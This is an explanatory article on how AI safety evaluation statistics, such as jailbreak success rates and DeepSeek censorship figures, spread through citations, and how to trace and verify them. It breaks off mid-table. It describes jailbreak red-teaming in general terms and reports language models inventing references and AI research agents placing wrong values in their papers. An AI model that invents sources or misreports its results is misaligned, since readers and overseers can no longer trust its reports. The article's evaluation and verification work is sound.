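# How unverified AI safety statistics spread through reviews and policy documents, and how to check them

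## What an AI evaluation statistic is and how it reaches a reader

An AI evaluation statistic is a number produced by testing an AI system. In AI safety it is usually a percentage, such as the share of harmful requests that a chatbot answered. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body inside the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published a typical one in September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the most secure model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, which alters a prompt to get past a system's safeguards. The American models in the same comparison responded to 8%.

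Lawmakers, software buyers and journalists rely on AI evaluation statistics, but few of them see the tests that produced the numbers. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act uses results on benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) to sort AI models by risk, as Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues point out in *Validating Claims About AI* (2025). Many of the statistics in circulation are unverified, meaning that nobody independent of the producer has reproduced or checked them.

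### The parts of a test

In an invented example, a research team wants to know how readily a chatbot, Model X, helps criminals. The team writes 200 prompts, each asking for something the chatbot ought to refuse, such as a phishing email aimed at pensioners. It sends each prompt once, with no other instructions, to the version of Model X that the developer released on 3 March. It sets the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, to 0.7. A second language model then uses a written rubric to mark each answer as a refusal or as help. It marks 46 as help, and the team reports that Model X has an attack success rate of 23%.

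The 23% may change if any of those choices changes. Ten governments and the bodies that test AI for them have tried to specify the choices in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It asks evaluators to record the model version, the company serving the model, the exact version of the test code and every setting, because the logs may be impossible to interpret later without them. The company matters because two providers can offer nominally the same model with materially different capabilities. Answers also vary a little from run to run, even at temperature zero.

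The team in the example was red teaming, which means testing a system by trying to make it misbehave. NIST's glossary defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* more broadly, as any structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system. In public discussion, the term has often narrowed to mean trying out prompts on chatbots. CSET, a Georgetown University research center, has noted that this drops part of what the term meant in cybersecurity. Much red teaming produces no statistic. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compare this kind of work to an existence proof, because the testers want examples of bad behavior and one is enough. A reader who is told that a red team "broke" a model therefore can't tell from that how often the model fails.

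The attack success rate is the share of harmful goals in a test for which someone or something judged the response to be a failure of the safeguards. The name misleads slightly, because the rate counts goals and not attacks. Suppose the team had sent each of its 200 prompts ten times and counted a goal as met if any of the ten answers helped. If every prompt had the same 23% chance of success on every try, the rate would come out at 1 − 0.77¹⁰, or about 93%, for the same model and the same prompts. (Real prompts differ in difficulty, so the real jump would be smaller.)

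The judge is whoever or whatever decides whether an answer counts as a failure. It can be a person, a simple rule such as searching the answer for "I can't help with that", or, very often now, another language model. Judges make mistakes, so the International Network tells evaluators to compare an automated judge with human markers on a representative sample. The estimand is the real-world quantity that the team wants the statistic to estimate. For Model X, that might be the chance that the chatbot helps a real criminal who asks it for something. The test uses two hundred prompts written in an office, which may be a poor substitute for real criminals' requests.

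Real tests have the same parts but are more complicated. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI sent 30 plainly malicious cyber-misuse requests to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. It sent them first as written and then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on the model. Other models graded the answers. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and warned that tests through the developer's service might give different results, especially on safeguards.

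### Who publishes the number first

Many safety statistics first appear in a preprint, a research paper made public before or without peer review and often revised in numbered versions. Preprints used to circulate mainly among researchers, but policy documents now cite them too. Researchers gain attention and citations from a striking number. If they have invented a new jailbreak, a high success rate is also their main evidence that it works better than older ones.

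Developers have the opposite interest. They usually publish a system card with a new model, a long document describing the tests they ran, and they would like the failure rates in it to be low. Anthropic, for example, reported that its Claude Opus 5 kept high "harmless response rates" on harmful requests while seldom refusing innocent ones. Direct evidence on developers' motives is thin, but *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with ten people from organizations that build models. One said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said that companies stay silent about their environmental impact to avoid looking bad. The sample is small and the interviews concerned bias, privacy and similar issues, but they suggest that missing figures in a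 system card are a bigger worry than invented ones.

Developers can also be frank about limitations in their system cards, and they sometimes revise the cards after publication. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a passage acknowledging that observing no failures does not establish reliability. Anthropic corrected some figures and one test setting in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 within two days.

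A developer's blog post is shorter and usually explains less of the method. In one, OpenAI announced that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests on a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a typical headline number in that it is precise, favorable, and drawn from a test the company assembled itself.

Security companies sell protection, so an alarming failure rate is good advertising for them. In early 2025, Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 jailbreak prompts on DeepSeek's R1 model, and within days Fortune (2025) reported on the chatbot's security holes.

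Governments have interests too. The US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the release of CAISI's DeepSeek results to argue that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". Every producer of statistics has interests, which are a reason to check its numbers but don't make the 94% figure wrong.

Researchers often sort tests by the tester's distance from the developer. *FLARE-AI* (2026) distinguishes first-party testing (in-house), second-party (under contract) and third-party (independent). The distinction is useful, but a third party such as Cisco, which tested DeepSeek, is still not an independent source on its own number. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues scored the detail of published social-impact evaluations from 0 to 3 and found an average of 0.77 for developers' reports and 2.64 for third parties'. Third parties do not always document their work better, however, and the study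 included only peer-reviewed papers from them, which must account for some of the gap.

### Why later authors repeat numbers

A number passes from its first source into the secondary literature, which includes survey papers that map a research field, reviews, policy reports and journalism. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a policy report, cites a numbered reference for its figure that the cost of training leading models grows roughly 3.5 times a year, and readers have to consult that reference to see how the figure was derived. News coverage is faster, and Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported several of CAISI's DeepSeek results three days after their release, properly attributing them to the center.

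Almost nobody who repeats a number has rerun the test. The plainest reason is convenience, since using a reported result requires no computation, as Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues remark. The reason people give most readily is cost. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) argues that poorer researchers and communities can't afford large-scale testing. That seems right for big test suites but is less convincing for small tests. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) put six current models through 408 question games for $363.15 in total. The delay came from waiting for answers, which took over 25 hours for the slowest model. A 50-prompt safety test should cost less, though someone would still have to obtain the prompts, set up the judge and read the output.

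Lack of access is a harder barrier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that leading companies have internal systems more capable than any they release, and outsiders cannot test those at all. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that developers take part in outside assessment voluntarily and frequently update systems without giving assessors access again. Sometimes testers use a version that the public never gets. For its capability comparisons in the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI used versions of three American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, so a reviewer with an ordinary account cannot repeat those comparisons.

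When a developer withdraws a model that it never released for download, outsiders can no longer rerun the tests behind the model's statistics, and a reviewer may not notice that the model is gone. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a public record of evaluation results with a field for whether a model or benchmark is still maintained. That field was empty for all 635 benchmarks covered.

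Deadlines also lead policy staff to copy the percentage. The staff whom Reuel, Chim and colleagues interviewed all wanted clear takeaways, because people in their position have little time to piece together technical detail.

### Four levels of checking

How much trust a repeated number deserves depends partly on what anyone has done to check it. It helps to separate four levels:

1. The producer has reported the number, and that is all.
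2. The person citing the number has read it in the original source.
3. Someone has recomputed it from data that the producer released.
4. An independent team has run the test again and reached a compatible result.

A reader who opens the Model X paper reaches the second level. She learns that the 23% came from 200 prompts, tried once each on the March version, and she can spot a misquotation. She still cannot tell whether the judge marked the answers accurately, so the number remains unverified. To reach the third level, she would need the 200 answers and the judge's marks. She could then mark the answers herself and perhaps find 39 failures instead of 46. She would need a new run to find a fault in the original one, such as a wrongly configured model, because recomputing uses the same faulty answers.

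*REPRO-Bench* (2025) explains that social scientists, following the US National Academies, use "reproducibility" for consistent results from the same data and "replicability" for results that hold up with new data. AI testers tend to use these terms more loosely. For example, CAISI wrote that it "reproduced" two of Z.ai's results, although it had run the model afresh, which is the fourth level.

Few AI evaluation results are reproduced by a second party. In Reuel, Chim and colleagues' collection, 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. For safety benchmarks, that party was seldom the developer, but a single outside result is still unreproduced. Scores from different organizations could be compared in 181 cases, and in 94 of those they differed by more than a 5% threshold. The threshold does not account for chance variation, so some of those differences are probably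 noise.

An unverified number may still be accurate. Z.ai published GLM-5.2's scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on the AIME 2026 mathematics contest. CAISI later reran both tests, mainly to check that its own setup was working, and confirmed the scores.

CAISI's testing gave less support to another of Z.ai's claims, that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest downloadable model for coding, but measured it as significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on its own software benchmark. This does not show that Z.ai misreported any score, because the company cited different tests. CAISI keeps its benchmark private, so outsiders cannot recompute its figure either, which makes that figure unverified by the same definition used for everyone else.

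### What can go missing

A statistic tends to lose explanatory detail as it passes from one document to another, and sometimes the producer is the first to leave it out. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a one-page summary of the 21-page assessment, reports that the model blocks fewer sensitive biology questions than American models but omits how CAISI graded the answers. Any summary has to leave things out, but three kinds of omission are harmful.

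The method is how the tester got the number. Published scores for the model LLaMA 65B on the knowledge test MMLU include both 63.7 and 48.8. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difference to the software that ran the test. A reader who sees only one of these scores can't tell from it that the other exists.

Context is the set of conditions under which the number holds. CAISI's 94% is the share of malicious requests that one DeepSeek model complied with when a jailbreak was used. Without the jailbreak condition, the figure would mean that DeepSeek's chatbot complies with nearly every malicious request, which CAISI did not report.

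Two numbers are comparable if they measure the same thing. When Claude Fable 5 declined certain questions, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered in its place. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI therefore published two sets of scores, one that included the older model's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. If a table compares Fable 5's score from the first set with a rival's score that counts refusals as failures, the two scores are not comparable.

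## Tracing a number back to its first source

Someone who meets a percentage without its method or conditions can often recover both by following the number back along its citation chain, the series of documents through which it passed on the way from its first source. The work is mostly a matter of opening footnotes, in this order:

1. Copy the exact sentence that contains the number, along with the document's title, date and page. A paraphrase tends to drop small words such as "reportedly" or "up to", and those are often the words that changed.
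2. Open the footnote or link attached to the sentence. If there is none, search for the number together with the name of the AI system, and limit the search to dates before the document appeared.
3. Find the number in the cited document, copy that sentence as well, and open its footnote in turn. Stop at a document whose authors report their own test. They should name the system, describe the prompts and explain how they counted.
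4. For each document along the way, write down what somebody counted, out of what, who did the counting, and how the writer hedged.

The fourth step is worth doing even when two neighboring sentences in a chain seem to mean the same thing, as they usually do, because differences are much easier to see in columns. Someone who finishes all four steps has read the number in its original source, which is only the second of the four levels of checking.

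### When the trail breaks

Links die. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine keeps dated copies of many web pages, and the address of each copy contains the date on which the Archive made it (20250310 is 10 March 2025). The best copy is the one closest to the day the citing author read the page, since people edit pages after publishing them. If the Archive has nothing, a search for the exact title may find the page at a new address, or turn up the same test in a dataset listing or a later paper by the same people. Failing that, one can write to the author. If nobody can produce the original, a writer who still wants the number should name the document where they found it and admit that the source is missing. (A title that no search turns up may also be a language model's invention.)

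In a circular citation, one document cites a second for the number and the second cites the first, sometimes through two or three others. Publication dates usually show which document to check. The earliest one can't have taken the number from a later one unless someone edited it afterwards, so its original version either reports a test, cites something outside the circle, or gives the number without support. In the last case, the number has no known source and shouldn't be repeated.

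A footnote may also lead only to a news story. Journalists sometimes run their own tests, and then the story is the first source. More often the story names a company, university or agency, and going straight to that organization's website is quicker than working through the newspaper's sources. A news agency story that appears in many papers counts as one document, however many times a search engine lists it.

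### The 85% figure for DeepSeek

In April 2025, the Indian newspaper The Tribune published a widely repeated statistic about DeepSeek under the headline *US House Committee finds 85% of DeepSeek AI chatbot replies filtered*. The news agency ANI, which supplied the story, reported that the chatbot modifies or suppresses approximately 85% of its replies to match the narrative of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). ANI cited the Taipei Times rather than any document from the House committee. The Taipei Times had written that a report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP "revealed" that DeepSeek alters or suppresses "up to 85 percent of responses".

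The committee's public report uses the words "It has been reported" to introduce the claim that the chatbot alters or suppresses responses on topics the CCP considers politically sensitive "in 85% of cases". Footnote 23 cites a blog post of 28 January 2025 by Promptfoo, a company that helps other companies find weaknesses in AI applications, although the report's wording suggests a newspaper article. The committee cited the post directly, using an archived copy from 10 March.

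The first source is the blog post, Webster's *1,156 Questions Censored by DeepSeek*. It describes a test that Promptfoo ran on R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, with 1,360 prompts on subjects likely to attract Chinese censorship, and reports that "about 85% of this dataset is censored by DeepSeek". Webster is Promptfoo's chief executive, and the post also demonstrates the company's testing software.

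So the Indian reader was three steps away from the test. Other readers met different versions of the figure in the press release announcing the report, the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025); the law firm Mintz's *House Select Committee Publishes Report on DeepSeek*; the English-language outlet Taiwan News; and the policy website Tech Policy Press' *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying*. The table records each version as the fourth step recommends.

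| Document | Counted | Out of | Credited to | Hedge or qualifier | Change from its source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webster | R1's answers without a reasoning section | 1,360 prompts chosen as sensitive in China | Promptfoo | "about" | (first source) |
| The committee's report | Responses altered or suppressed | Responses on politically sensitive topics | Nobody in the text; Promptfoo in note 23 | "It has been reported" | R1 became "the DeepSeek chatbot"; one set of prompts became sensitive topics in general |
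| House Select Committee on China, press release | Responses manipulated | DeepSeek's responses | The committee, under "Key findings" | "More than" | Attribution to others gone; limit to sensitive topics gone; "more than" added |
| Mintz | Responses altered or suppressed | Responses on politically sensitive topics | "the House investigation" | None | "It has been reported" cut; credit moved to the committee |
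| Tech Policy Press | Responses censored or containing misinformation | Responses on politically sensitive issues | The committee's report | None | Misinformation added |
| Taiwan News | Content suppressed | Taiwan-related content | The committee's report | "more than" | Sensitive topics narrowed to Taiwan |
| Taipei Times | Responses altered or suppressed | The chatbot's responses | The committee's report | "up to" | Limit to sensitive topics gone; "up to" added |
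| The Tribune | Replies modified or suppressed | The chatbot's replies | The committee, by way of the Taipei Times | "approximately" | "Up to" became "approximately" |

The most damaging change occurred between the committee's report and its press release. In the report, the figure applies to responses to questions about sensitive topics. The release states that "More than 85% of DeepSeek's responses are manipulated", and mentions democracy, Taiwan, Hong Kong and human rights only as the content that the manipulation suppresses. Read literally, that claim covers responses to questions on any subject.

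No test supports the broader claim, and one that comes close to testing it is evidence against it. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked how often models refused questions on a broad range of social issues. DeepSeek refused 2.5% of the time in English and 2.7% in Chinese, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused 3.9%. DeepSeek's refusals clustered on Chinese political subjects. These figures understate the manipulation because they leave out answers that are slanted without being refusals, but slanted answers would have to be extremely common to raise the total from 3% to 85%.

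"More than" is also wrong, because 1,156 divided by 1,360 is exactly 85%. Similarly, the release changed an outside analyst's figure for DeepSeek's computer chips from "at least 60,000" to "over 60,000".

Mintz changed the claim more subtly. It quoted the committee's sentence accurately but left out the opening words, "It has been reported that," and said the House investigation "found" the rest. The mistake is easy to make because the report lists DeepSeek's manipulation of results among the investigation's findings and refers to side-by-side tests against American chatbots. But the report gives no prompts or counts for those tests. Mintz's clients would reasonably have believed that congressional investigators had measured DeepSeek's censorship, when the percentage came from a company's blog post that the investigators had cited.

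Someone who collected these articles might also think five organizations had confirmed the figure, though all of them depend on one run of one set of prompts.

News stories can repeat a number without losing the details needed to trace it. An early one, Wccftech's *DeepSeek Avoids 85 Percent of Prompts Related to Sensitive Topics Surrounding China*, reported that R1 had refused 85 percent of 1,360 prompts, which is enough to help a reader find the source. The count was missing again by August 2026, when IANS's *Chinese AI models lack credible data due to censorship* repeated a figure of roughly 85 percent of prompts from an East Asia Forum article, a year and a half after a test of one early model.

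The House Select Committee on China itself seems to have stopped relying on the number. When the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek from the IT systems of federal civilian agencies in October 2026, the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, welcomed the order in the committee's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). He recalled the 2025 investigation and its charges of spying and theft but gave no percentage for censorship.

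### What Promptfoo counted

Promptfoo's staff wrote seed questions on topics such as Taiwanese independence, the Cultural Revolution and Xi Jinping, then used synthetic data generation to extend them to about 20 prompts per topic. One prompt asked how to get around local media restrictions and broadcast pro-independence messages in Taipei. R1 replied with a paragraph about Taiwan having been part of China since ancient times.

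R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers. Webster noticed that its stock nationalistic answers came without any reasoning, so the test counted an answer as refused if the reasoning section was missing. This rule is crude but probably works well for this model. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025), a separate study of R1's censorship, also identified missing reasoning as a sign of censorship. Of the roughly 10,000 censored answers it collected, 97.3% were template statements favorable to China and 2.7% were outright refusals. The committee's phrase "alters or suppresses" therefore describes R1's behavior more fairly than "refused", the word Webster and many journalists used.

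The rule misses answers that R1 reasons about and then distorts, so 85% may be too low, but the choice of prompts may make it too high. Webster remarked that the 15% or so that got through were generally not specific enough to China. Promptfoo would have got a lower percentage with vaguer prompts and a higher one with more specific prompts. The figure can't be read as a rate for "sensitive topics", because nobody has defined that population or sampled from it.

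The test also had no comparison group, though Webster promised to run it on American models in a later post. *R1dacted*, by Naseh and colleagues, provides a rough comparison. It describes a "CCP dataset" on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, that is almost certainly Promptfoo's. It reports that OpenAI's o3-mini-high also censored around 83% of the prompts in the dataset, and that a large fraction of the prompts were harmful or unsafe regardless of their political framing. *R1dacted* calls refusals that most models share "global censorship" and refusals peculiar to one model "local censorship", and concludes that the dataset mostly captures the global kind.

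That conclusion seems too generous to R1. Answering a dubious request with a speech on national unity is different from declining because the request is dubious, even if both are recorded as refusals. But the 83% does rule out a common reading of the original statistic, that the gap between DeepSeek and its American rivals is roughly 85%.

Naseh and colleagues give the size of the dataset as 1,156 prompts, but Promptfoo's dataset listing on Hugging Face shows about 1,360. According to the title of Webster's post, 1,156 is the number of prompts R1 refused. Naseh and colleagues may have copied the figure from that title, or they may have tested only the refused prompts, in which case their 83% has a different denominator from Promptfoo's 85%.

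### What other tests of DeepSeek found

Academic audits leave little doubt that DeepSeek's models censor political answers. Their percentages are far apart.

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (PNAS Nexus, 2026), Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question in 100 separate conversations per model. They drew the questions from events that Chinese censors had removed from social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. When the questions were in Chinese, DeepSeek refused about 36% of the time and GPT-4o never did. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, meaning they failed to convey the key facts, compared with 6% to 10% for the models from outside China. The gap in refusals was much smaller on the 30 least sensitive questions, which counts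 against the idea that Chinese models are just worse at answering. Pan and Xu note that their study is observational and can't establish that Chinese regulation caused the refusals.

In their study, a response counted as a refusal only if it was short and contained a stock phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot". A long patriotic statement about Taiwan would not count, but it would under Promptfoo's rule if it came without reasoning.

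A much lower figure comes from Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*. They took 646 topics from China Digital Times, an archive of material censored in China, and asked R1 in Mandarin to comment on each one as a social issue. They used DeepSeek's own programming interface in February and March 2025. R1 gave an error message or a blank for 12 topics, or 1.9%. For another 72 it reasoned about the topic and then produced an answer containing none of the prompt's key terms. Neither thing happened with 20 comparison topics unrelated to China. (The paper gives the 72 as 11.1% of the topics that got a reply. They are in fact 11.1% of all 646, and 11.4% of those with a reply, a slip that changes nothing but is the sort of thing a reader can find in a minute with a calculator.)

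R1 produced on-topic reasoning for every topic except those 12, so Promptfoo's rule would have given about 2% for the same answers. This is the most useful comparison available because the model name and the rule are the same, yet the result drops from 85% to 2%.

At the other extreme, *R1dacted* used GPT-4.1 to write 30 questions on each of 96 sensitive subjects, and R1 censored all 30 for 66 of the subjects. The lowest rate was two-thirds, for the Great Leap Forward. The paper also contains a 100% figure that is easy to misuse. R1 censored all 10,030 English prompts in the main dataset, but only because the dataset kept only prompts that R1 had censored. DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose model, censored about 13% of the same prompts.

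It isn't clear why the two audits got such different results for R1. Qiu and colleagues suggest that *R1dacted* found a high rate because it tested smaller "distilled" versions of R1, which might be more restricted. This misreads *R1dacted*, which found heavy censorship in the full R1, while the distilled models censored at most 0.3% of the prompts. Language is also an unlikely explanation, since R1 still censored 99.6% of the 10,030 prompts after they were translated into Chinese. The wording of the requests and the breadth of the topics seem more likely explanations. A general invitation to comment on a social issue leaves a model more ways to answer than a pointed question about Xi Jinping, and Qiu and colleagues' topics included technology and the environment, where they detected no censorship.

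The result may also depend on how the model is accessed. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) asked 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China and measured how far each model's answers departed from those of mostly Western models. R1's answers departed unusually far, but those from a copy hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not. This is hard to reconcile with *R1dacted*, which found the censorship in the version that anyone can download. The host's settings or the different scoring methods might explain the difference. Promptfoo reached R1 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to companies hosting models, and Webster's post doesn't record which company's servers answered. Promptfoo also didn't test the consumer chatbot, which the committee's report describes as having an extra layer of automatic filtering.

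Academic results also get distorted when other publications cite them. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment* reports that the Chinese models in Pan and Xu's PNAS Nexus study refused between 30% and 60% of the time. The range in the study starts at 10%, the rate for a model called ChatGLM. Starting at 30% makes the Chinese models look more alike than Pan and Xu found.

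CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek also included politically sensitive questions, but it produced a different sort of figure. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that the V3.1 model aligned with misleading CCP talking points in 5% of its English responses and 12% of its Chinese ones. Axios reported that American models produced a quarter as many inaccurate and misleading answers of this kind. The 5% does not correct the 85%, because CAISI counted false or misleading content in answers, and a model that refuses to discuss Tiananmen Square adds nothing to that count.

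All the percentages for R1 are also getting out of date. DeepSeek updated the model in May 2025. China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, reviewed results from the testing site SpeechMap.ai and noticed that the new version's answers to China-sensitive questions were more tightly controlled than those of its predecessors.

The more convincing recent tests compare one model's responses to two kinds of question. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), DeepSeek explicitly refused 90.3% of English prompts about China and 11.1% of those about other countries. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested how readily models go along with political claims. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of benign prompts but 18% of prompts critical of China, many of which repeated what mainstream newspapers and human rights groups have published. Claude Opus 5 complied more often with the prompts critical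 of China (83%) than with the benign ones (70%). The exact rates still depend on who wrote the prompts, but a gap of nearly 80 points within one model is much harder to attribute to that choice or to general caution about politics.

A writer can therefore state with little hedging that DeepSeek's models censor political subjects that are sensitive in China. If the statement needs a percentage from the Promptfoo test, it is accurate to say that in January 2025 R1 gave canned answers to about 85% of 1,360 prompts that Promptfoo had picked because China was likely to censor them.

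## Checking that the cited source exists, supports the number and still stands

The 85% figure for DeepSeek traced back to a blog post that anyone could open and read. Other footnotes may name a paper that doesn't exist, a real paper that gives a different number, or a paper whose author has since withdrawn the number. Anyone about to repeat a number should check that the cited source is real (an existence check), that it says what the writer cites it for (a support check), and that the number's producer still stands behind it. It makes sense to start with the existence check, which usually takes a few minutes, because the other problems only show up on reading.

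### Sources that do not exist

Language models often invent references when someone asks them for a reading list. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for papers in 40 areas of computer science, ten to thirty at a time, then searched for each title in bibliographic databases and on the web. Of the 331,809 references extracted from the answers, 50.3% were invalid. The rate ranged from 14% for DeepSeek's V3.1 model to 95% for a small model from Tencent, with OpenAI's GPT-5 at 51%. It was higher for more recent papers, rising from about 28% of references dated 2000 to 99% of those dated 2025.

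These percentages are easy to misuse. All 13 models are more than a year old. Xu and colleagues asked them for references in bulk, while a writer usually wants a source for one particular claim. The researchers switched on web search in some runs, but through an intermediary service, which they warn may not have activated the vendors' own search tools. So the results mostly describe what older models do from memory. They are very weak evidence of how many references in published papers are false, which is a much smaller share.

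To measure that share, Xu and colleagues ran their checking software over 56,381 papers that eight AI and computer security conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. The software extracted about 2.2 million references and flagged 2,530 whose titles had no close match anywhere. Sixteen research assistants then spent about a month looking for the flagged items by hand. They found that 1,301 were real publications and 490 were websites, code or other non-academic sources. That left 739 invalid references in 604 papers. Nobody could trace 603 of the 739, and the other 136 were real works with seriously wrong details.

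A writer can report this result as two correct but very different percentages. The 604 papers are 1.07% of the collection, while the 739 references are 0.03% of all references in it, or about one in 3,000. The percentage of papers is much higher because a paper has about 39 references on average and is counted if even one of them is bad. If a writer quotes "1%" without saying "of papers", readers may take it as the share of references that are bad and overestimate that share about thirtyfold.

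The count of 739 is also a minimum. The team checked 400 of the references the software had passed and found nothing wrong, but that result is still compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 0.75% (statisticians get this limit by dividing three by the sample size). At that rate, the software would have missed some 16,000 more bad references. It also compared only titles, so it would have passed a real title with invented authors.

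AI did not invent all of these references. In each year from 2020 to 2024, between 0.76% and 0.98% of papers had at least one invalid reference, and part of that period came before ChatGPT. One paper at a 2022 security conference cited a 2021 paper called "Heimdallr" that isn't in the cited proceedings. The share rose to 1.61% in 2025. AI writing tools might explain that increase, but Xu and colleagues say their data can't establish the cause.

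In computational linguistics, the increase was much steeper. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined all 17,842 papers from six Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) conferences held in 2024 and 2025. It found at least one nonexistent reference in 20 of the 7,236 papers from 2024 (0.28%) and in 275 of the 10,606 papers from 2025 (2.59%). At the last of the six conferences, the rate was 3.7%. Each paper was checked only until one nonexistent reference was found, so the results don't give a rate per reference. The check covered only references that mentioned an ACL conference or arXiv, the main preprint server in AI, so it probably missed some nonexistent ones.

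At that last conference, a new area for the safety and alignment of language models was among those with a relatively high share of affected papers. The numbers for individual areas are small, but people who rely on AI safety papers have no reason to think their field is less affected than neighboring fields.

Rates in other fields differ, and so do the ways of counting. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) identifies 30 invented references in 14 computing education papers, with the count at one conference rising from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. In biomedicine, the rate was 16.7 per 10,000 papers for review articles and 10.6 for other papers, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*. The rate for reviews is far below the rate in computational linguistics, but people rely on reviews to learn the findings of a whole literature. The Decoder's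 *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* reports that the biomedical rate has risen more than twelvefold since 2023.

Conferences have begun to act on citations to literature that doesn't exist. During final checks on the papers it had accepted for 2026, ACL found over 100 with such citations. Software flagged the references, and people confirmed that the cited works didn't exist. The organizers rejected the papers and later decided that the authors would have to resubmit through the normal process. Sakai and colleagues had argued against immediate penalties because an author can pick up a nonexistent reference without using a chatbot.

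One of their examples comes from AI safety. Google Scholar, the search engine that many researchers use to find papers, listed "Distraction-based attack prompts" as a 2024 ACL paper about an effective way to jailbreak language models. The conference published no such paper, and none of the listed authors' papers there could be the one meant. At least two later papers cite it. Milder errors spread the same way. Xu and colleagues found 16 papers that cited a well-known robustness method under the same wrong title, which they traced to the "cite" button on OpenReview, a website that hosts conference reviews.

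Few people catch these errors before publication. Of the 94 researchers in Xu and colleagues' survey, 41.5% admitted pasting in reference entries without checking them. The paper also reports that 76.7% of reviewers don't check references thoroughly, though that is 23 of 30 people.

### How to do an existence check

A search result is therefore weak evidence that a paper exists. It is better to open the paper itself, on the publisher's website or through its DOI (digital object identifier, a permanent code that should lead to one publication). If there is no DOI, the conference's or journal's table of contents will do. The title, authors, venue, year and page numbers should all match those in the reference. *Testing Our Foundations* describes a false reference that would have passed a search for the title alone. The title was real and the conference was correct, but none of the listed authors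 had written the paper, and no paper in the proceedings started on the page given.

Software is useful for checking long reference lists as long as nobody treats its flags as proof that a reference is invented. Suppose that 10,000 references include 14 invented ones, and that a tool catches 13 of them but also flags 0.4% of the real ones, which is about the share that fell below the similarity threshold Xu and colleagues used. The tool then raises about 40 false alarms, so about three out of four flags are wrong. That proportion rises as invented references become rarer.

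Test results can hide the problem if the test set contains many more fakes than a normal paper. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) notes that the reported precision of one tool, CiteAudit, fell from 95% on references generated for the test to 75% on a real-world collection. Chatbots can also be unreliable at this task. Xu and colleagues gave their 13 models 100 references, half of them real, and the models judged 38% correctly on average, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Newer models with proper search tools probably do better, but looking up a reference is faster than checking a chatbot's answer about it.

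### Real sources that do not support the number

A cited source can exist but not contain the number, or it can give the number as a measure of something else. The law firm Mintz made this kind of mistake with the DeepSeek figure.

*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) closely examines this kind of error in papers by AI research agents, which are systems built on language models that run experiments and write up the results. The papers came from an earlier benchmark in which nine agents each attempted 15 open scientific problems. Only 21 of the 135 papers passed an integrity review by another AI model. People tend to describe such failures as fabrication. The benchmark's creators had released the agents' working files, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues could look up where the numbers had come from.

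Of 256 hand-labeled numbers from 18 submissions, 45 were settings or extraction errors, not results, and 158 matched the right result in the agent's files. Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 were real values that belonged to something else, and 6 were missing from the files. Those 6 may not be inventions, because an agent could have computed a value without saving it or taken it from an earlier paper.

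The team deliberately included extra numbers that its checking software had already confirmed, which makes the sample look more accurate than the papers were. The 53 therefore shouldn't be read as an error rate for AI-written papers. After correcting for the extra numbers, the team estimated that about 81% of unsupported numbers were real values in the wrong place, compared with 89% in the raw sample.

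The misplaced values followed a few patterns:

| Error | What the agent's paper reported | What the value was in its files |
|---|---|---|
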